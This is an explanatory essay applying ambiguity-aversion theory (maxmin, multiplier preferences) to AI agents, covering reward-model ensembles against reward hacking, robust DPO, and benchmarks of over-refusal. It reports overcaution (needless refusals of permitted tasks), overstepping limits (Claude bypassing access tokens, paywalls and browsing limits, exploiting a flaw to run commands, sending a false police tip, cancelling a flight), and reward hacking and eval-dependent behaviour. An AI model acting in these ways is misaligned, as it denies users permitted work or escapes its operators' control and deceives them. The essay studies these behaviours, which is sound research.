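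An operator could avoid some of these problems by measuring their own attitude to ambiguity. *Measuring ambiguity attitude* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this for Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, and applies the measure to the American and Dutch populations. But even an accurate measurement wouldn't show that the agent should share the operator's attitude. People sometimes value a narrow event above a broader one that contains it, and no designer would want an agent to copy that. A designer who copies people's aversion to ambiguity but not their mistakes needs a reason other than the fact that people choose this way.

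Small stakes also limit what these experiments can show. A participant in the Dutch survey could win 20 euros and lose nothing, and could expect another chance six months later. If Hill is right that people demand more confidence as the stakes rise, such bets show only how much confidence they demand for small stakes. The confidence they demand for high stakes matters most for irreversible harm, and an experimenter cannot ethically expose subjects to that.

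## Worst-case training and over-refusal in language models

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a language model what a good reply looks like. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. If this training goes on for long enough, the language model finds replies that score well but that people would dislike, a problem known as overoptimisation or reward hacking.

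### Several reward models as an ambiguity set

One protection is to train several reward models and treat them as an ambiguity set. This set covers what people would think of a reply, not the probabilities of events, but the developer has a similar choice of rules. If $k$ reward models give a reply the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$, the language model can train on their mean, on the lowest score, or on the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

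$$\bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2.$$

Suppose five reward models score a plan to run the clean-up script. Four give it 10 and one gives it −12, while all five give 0 to leaving the server alone. An agent that maximises the mean score runs the script, because its mean is 5.6. An agent that maximises the minimum score leaves the server alone, because the script's minimum is −12. The variance of the script's scores is 77.4, so an agent that subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean runs the script only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.072.

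In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules by applying the penalised worst case behind Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences to the spread of scores. The result approaches the mean when the penalty $\kappa$ is very large and the minimum when it is very small. The variance rule is the approximation that Ni and colleagues used for offline agents, with $\lambda = 1/(2\kappa)$. It is exact for normally distributed scores but can be very inaccurate for others. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it values running the script at −33, far below the lowest score from any reward model, whereas the exact formula gives −10.4.

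Training on the minimum is also more pessimistic than maxmin over the same reward models, because it takes the minimum separately for every reply. Suppose one reward model scores two replies at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. A language model that gives each reply half the time averages 0.5 under either reward model, so its maxmin value is 0.5, but it gets 0 if each reply is given the lower of its two scores.

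### Early results with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters each, on its preferences. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

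In one set of tests, the language model generated up to 12,500 replies to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. With noisy labels, picking by the mean score eventually led to worse replies according to the large model, but picking by the minimum or the penalised mean did not. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

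Coste and colleagues also trained the language model directly on the scores. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original language model eliminated it. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimisation took a weight of 0.2, which lowered the quality of the replies considerably. The choice of weight mattered less for the variance penalty, since most values of $\lambda$ they tried worked about equally well. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

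### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues' reward models differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. All members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels. If the raters liked long replies too much, every member would learn to score long replies too highly, and the ensemble would show no disagreement about them.

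Adding members to the ensemble doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose each member's score is the true value plus a shared error and an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the lowest of five scores is then 1.16 below the mean score, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below. If all members overrate a bad reply by 5, the minimum of 100 scores still overrates it by about 2.5 on average. The same minimum underrates replies with no shared error by 2.51 on average. The shared error doesn't affect the variance penalty, because it shifts every member's score equally.

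*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a finding by Eisenstein and coauthors that ensembles work better when each member is pretrained separately with a different seed. Separate pretraining makes the members more varied, but it can't correct errors in the labels they share. The server agent would have the same problem if all its reward models had learned from ratings of work on older servers. They might all give the script 10 on a new type of server, and the ambiguity set would then be narrowest for the servers the agent knew least about.

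An alternative is to penalise unfamiliar replies even when the reward models agree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives such a penalty as a worst case. Let $h$ be the list of features by which a reward model represents a reply, and let $\Sigma$ describe how those features vary in the data from an earlier stage of training. If the reward model's weights may be off by any $\Delta$ with $\Delta^\top \Sigma \Delta \le B$, the largest possible overestimate of a reply's score is

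$$\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}.$$

The set allows only small errors in directions where the data vary a lot, because large ones would have shown up in the data, and allows bigger errors in directions where the data vary little. With a single feature, a reply at three standard deviations loses three times as much as a reply at one.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty when choosing the best of many replies. It draws on random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network and tends to predict badly on inputs unlike its training data. The paper proves that the penalty helps in simplified settings. But a correct answer to an unusual question may differ from the training data as much as a reply that exploits the reward model does, so a large penalty would suppress both, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids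 harmless novelty along with disasters.

### Robust preference optimisation

Developers can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs of preferred and rejected replies themselves. The robust version, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets it out, has an explicit radius $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q, \hat P) \le \rho} E_Q[\ell_\theta].$$

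Here $\hat P$ is the distribution of pairs in the data, $\ell_\theta$ is the DPO loss of a language model with parameters $\theta$, and $D$ is the chosen distance. At $\rho = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. With a KL set, the adversary can only reweight the existing pairs, while a Wasserstein set also lets it put weight on new pairs that resemble them. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) developed two practical algorithms and found that they helped when the preferences in use differed from those in training. It left reward hacking to future work.

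A large radius can be harmful when some labels are wrong, because the adversary puts more weight on the pairs where the language model does worst, and those are often the mislabelled ones. Suppose a quarter of the pairs are mislabelled, with a loss of 2 on each of these and 0.2 on each of the rest. At a KL radius of about 0.39 nats, the worst-case distribution puts two-thirds of its weight on the mislabelled pairs, so the language model would learn mainly from wrong labels.

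### How often agents stop without good reason

The scores in these experiments measure the quality of replies, not how often a finished model declines a task it should do. Researchers have to test that separately, on tasks where someone has decided in advance whether the model should proceed.

In the *BLINDSPOT* benchmark (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user talks to an agent for about 15 turns on average, sometimes with a legitimate goal and sometimes trying to manipulate the agent. A written policy and the current state of the simulated system determine which actions the agent may take, so a request that is allowed early on can be forbidden later, for example because an authorisation has expired. Across 13 models, the rate of over-refusal, in which the agent needlessly refuses or restricts a permitted task, ranged from 7 to 33 per cent. The rate of unsafe completion, in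 which the agent does something prohibited, ranged from 2 to 58 per cent.

Models with more over-refusals also tended to have more unsafe completions, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two rates. If the models differed only in how wide a set of dangers they considered, those with more over-refusals would have fewer unsafe completions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of both errors and Mistral Large 3 the highest. General ability probably explains much of the correlation, since the comparison includes models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and weak models make more mistakes of every kind. Some pairs of models do seem to differ mainly in how wide a set of dangers they considered. Claude Opus 4.6 had 4 per cent unsafe completions and 17 per cent over-refusals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 12 and 11 per cent.

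*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ only in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a conflicting record, that gives the agent a reason to stop or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts scores 0, as does one that always refuses. A maxmin agent with a very wide set of plausible models would always refuse if refusing were a safe fallback.

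The models did the right thing on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1 per cent of those they should not. The two best models scored almost the same on pairs, at 59.5 and 59.4 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5 per cent of the tasks it should carry out and 65.4 per cent of those it should not. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5 and 79.0 per cent, and was the only model better at stopping than at acting. It stopped needlessly on at most 23.5 per cent of the tasks it should have carried out, since some of those failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

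Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that change something, such as sending an email, with tasks that only ask for information. A model that weighed worst cases should usually be more careful with the first kind. Yet a judge model classified 63 per cent of responses as refusals when the task would change something and 62 per cent when it wouldn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

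### Turning the caution up

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly the instructions encouraged an agent to quit. The first version didn't mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit at any time, and the third said it must quit if it "cannot rule out negative consequences" or needed more information. They tested all three on 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios, and another model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the first version with the third for four of the models.

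| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Quit rate under strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The strict instructions are close to a maxmin rule with an almost unlimited set, because nobody can rule out every bad consequence of an action. An agent that followed them literally would have quit every time. No model did, so the models were using a narrower idea of which consequences to worry about.

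Averaged over all 12 models, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. But every scenario contained a hidden risk and an instruction that left out something important, so quitting was often the right answer. Helpfulness also had little room to fall, since it started at around 1 out of 3 for most models. An operator whose agent mostly does routine work would need the same comparison on routine tasks before adopting the strict instructions.

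Other researchers have adjusted caution inside the model, which made agents do less without making them much better at choosing what to do. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. In three models, the strongest setting that still produced coherent text removed 82 to 90 per cent of harmless tool calls. Under all three interventions the paper tested, at least half of the remaining calls were unsafe whenever the model still used a tool on more than a tenth of prompts.

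Developers face the same trade-off when they release models. Anthropic reported that, in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. For the more capable Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers that screen requests, and accepted that they would block some harmless uses. This resembles Hill's rule, under which caution grows with the stakes. Because these classifiers are separate from the model, some of the refusals users see are not evidence of how the model weighs outcomes.

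### Working around a restriction

The opposite error also occurred outside the benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude bypassed obstacles. In some cases it reached data that a website had restricted with an access token or a fee. In others it used link-shortening services to get around its browsing tool's limits, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description.

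Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. The report gives examples without a rate, so nobody can compare how often they occur with how often over-refusals occur in BLINDSPOT. But the cases show why a developer can't treat over-refusal as the only problem. In many of them, the model had a safe fallback, which was to stop and tell someone about the restriction. Liu and colleagues saw something similar from Claude Opus 4.7, the model with the best record of stopping in their benchmark. When a required checking tool was unavailable, it used another tool instead.

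### What a refusal reveals

An agent's refusal of a harmless task doesn't by itself show that the agent uses maxmin with too wide a set of models. Maxmin can lead to a refusal, but a language model that learned in training to decline requests of a certain kind can refuse without comparing any outcomes.

Wording is one likely cause of over-refusal. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports the XSTest benchmark's explanation that models refuse harmless prompts because they superficially resemble unsafe ones. A request to kill a process on a server, for instance, contains a violent verb. The preceding conversation matters too. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of earlier refusals before an ordinary task. Llama-3.1-8B never refused the task with no examples, but refused it 14.8 per cent of the time with 20. Qwen3-30B stayed below 1 per cent throughout. Llama's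 increase could reflect simple imitation. It could equally be that the model treats earlier refusals as evidence of a dangerous setting, which would widen a sensible agent's set of plausible models.

Some refusals aren't about danger. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts agents by whether they cite harm, a lack of necessary tools, both or neither. The source of a warning can also matter. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that sometimes declined to return results. When the tool declined, three of the agents abstained 83.7 per cent of the time on average, up from 24.4 per cent. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent, but a sentence in their instructions raised it to 17.3 per cent.

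An experimenter could test whether a model's choices follow maxmin by taking Liu and colleagues' paired design and changing, one at a time, the things that maxmin depends on. In the server example, the experimenter would give the model the payoffs, a best estimate of 0.02 for the probability of damage, and a range of plausible values that starts at 0. The table gives the predictions for three kinds of agent, the third of which ignores the numbers and refuses scripts with alarming names.

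| Change to the task | Agent that trusts the best estimate | Maxmin agent | Agent that reacts to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the range rises from 0.08 to 0.12 | runs the script both times | switches to the fallback | no change |
| With the top at 0.12, the fallback's value falls from 0 to −5 | runs the script both times | switches to running the script | no change |
| With the top at 0.12 and a fallback worth 0, the script's name changes from "purge" to "tidy" | runs the script both times | takes the fallback both times | switches to running the script |

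The second row is the most informative. An agent that had only learned to be wary of wide ranges would refuse at 0.12 regardless of the fallback's value, whereas a maxmin agent's switching point should move from 0.091 to 0.136. The experimenter should also include a version in which the damage probability is known to be exactly 0.02. A maxmin agent runs the script in that case, so a model that still refuses has some other reason, such as a strong dislike of large losses.

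None of the benchmarks above varies the range while holding the best estimate fixed. Stating the range in explicit numbers might prompt a model to do a calculation it would never do in ordinary work. A more natural test would give the agent either a log with 1 damaging run in 50 or a log with 20 in 1,000. Both logs have the same observed rate, but the longer one supports a much narrower set of plausible models.

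The model's guess about the test's purpose could also distort the results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that encounter warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models they tested made the right choice less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. An experimenter would therefore need to repeat the test with different stated purposes, ideally during ordinary work.

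Even then, a model that stopped running the script only when the top of the range reached 0.15 could be using either alpha-maxmin or plain maxmin with a narrower range than the one stated. Experimenters have the same problem telling the two apart in people.
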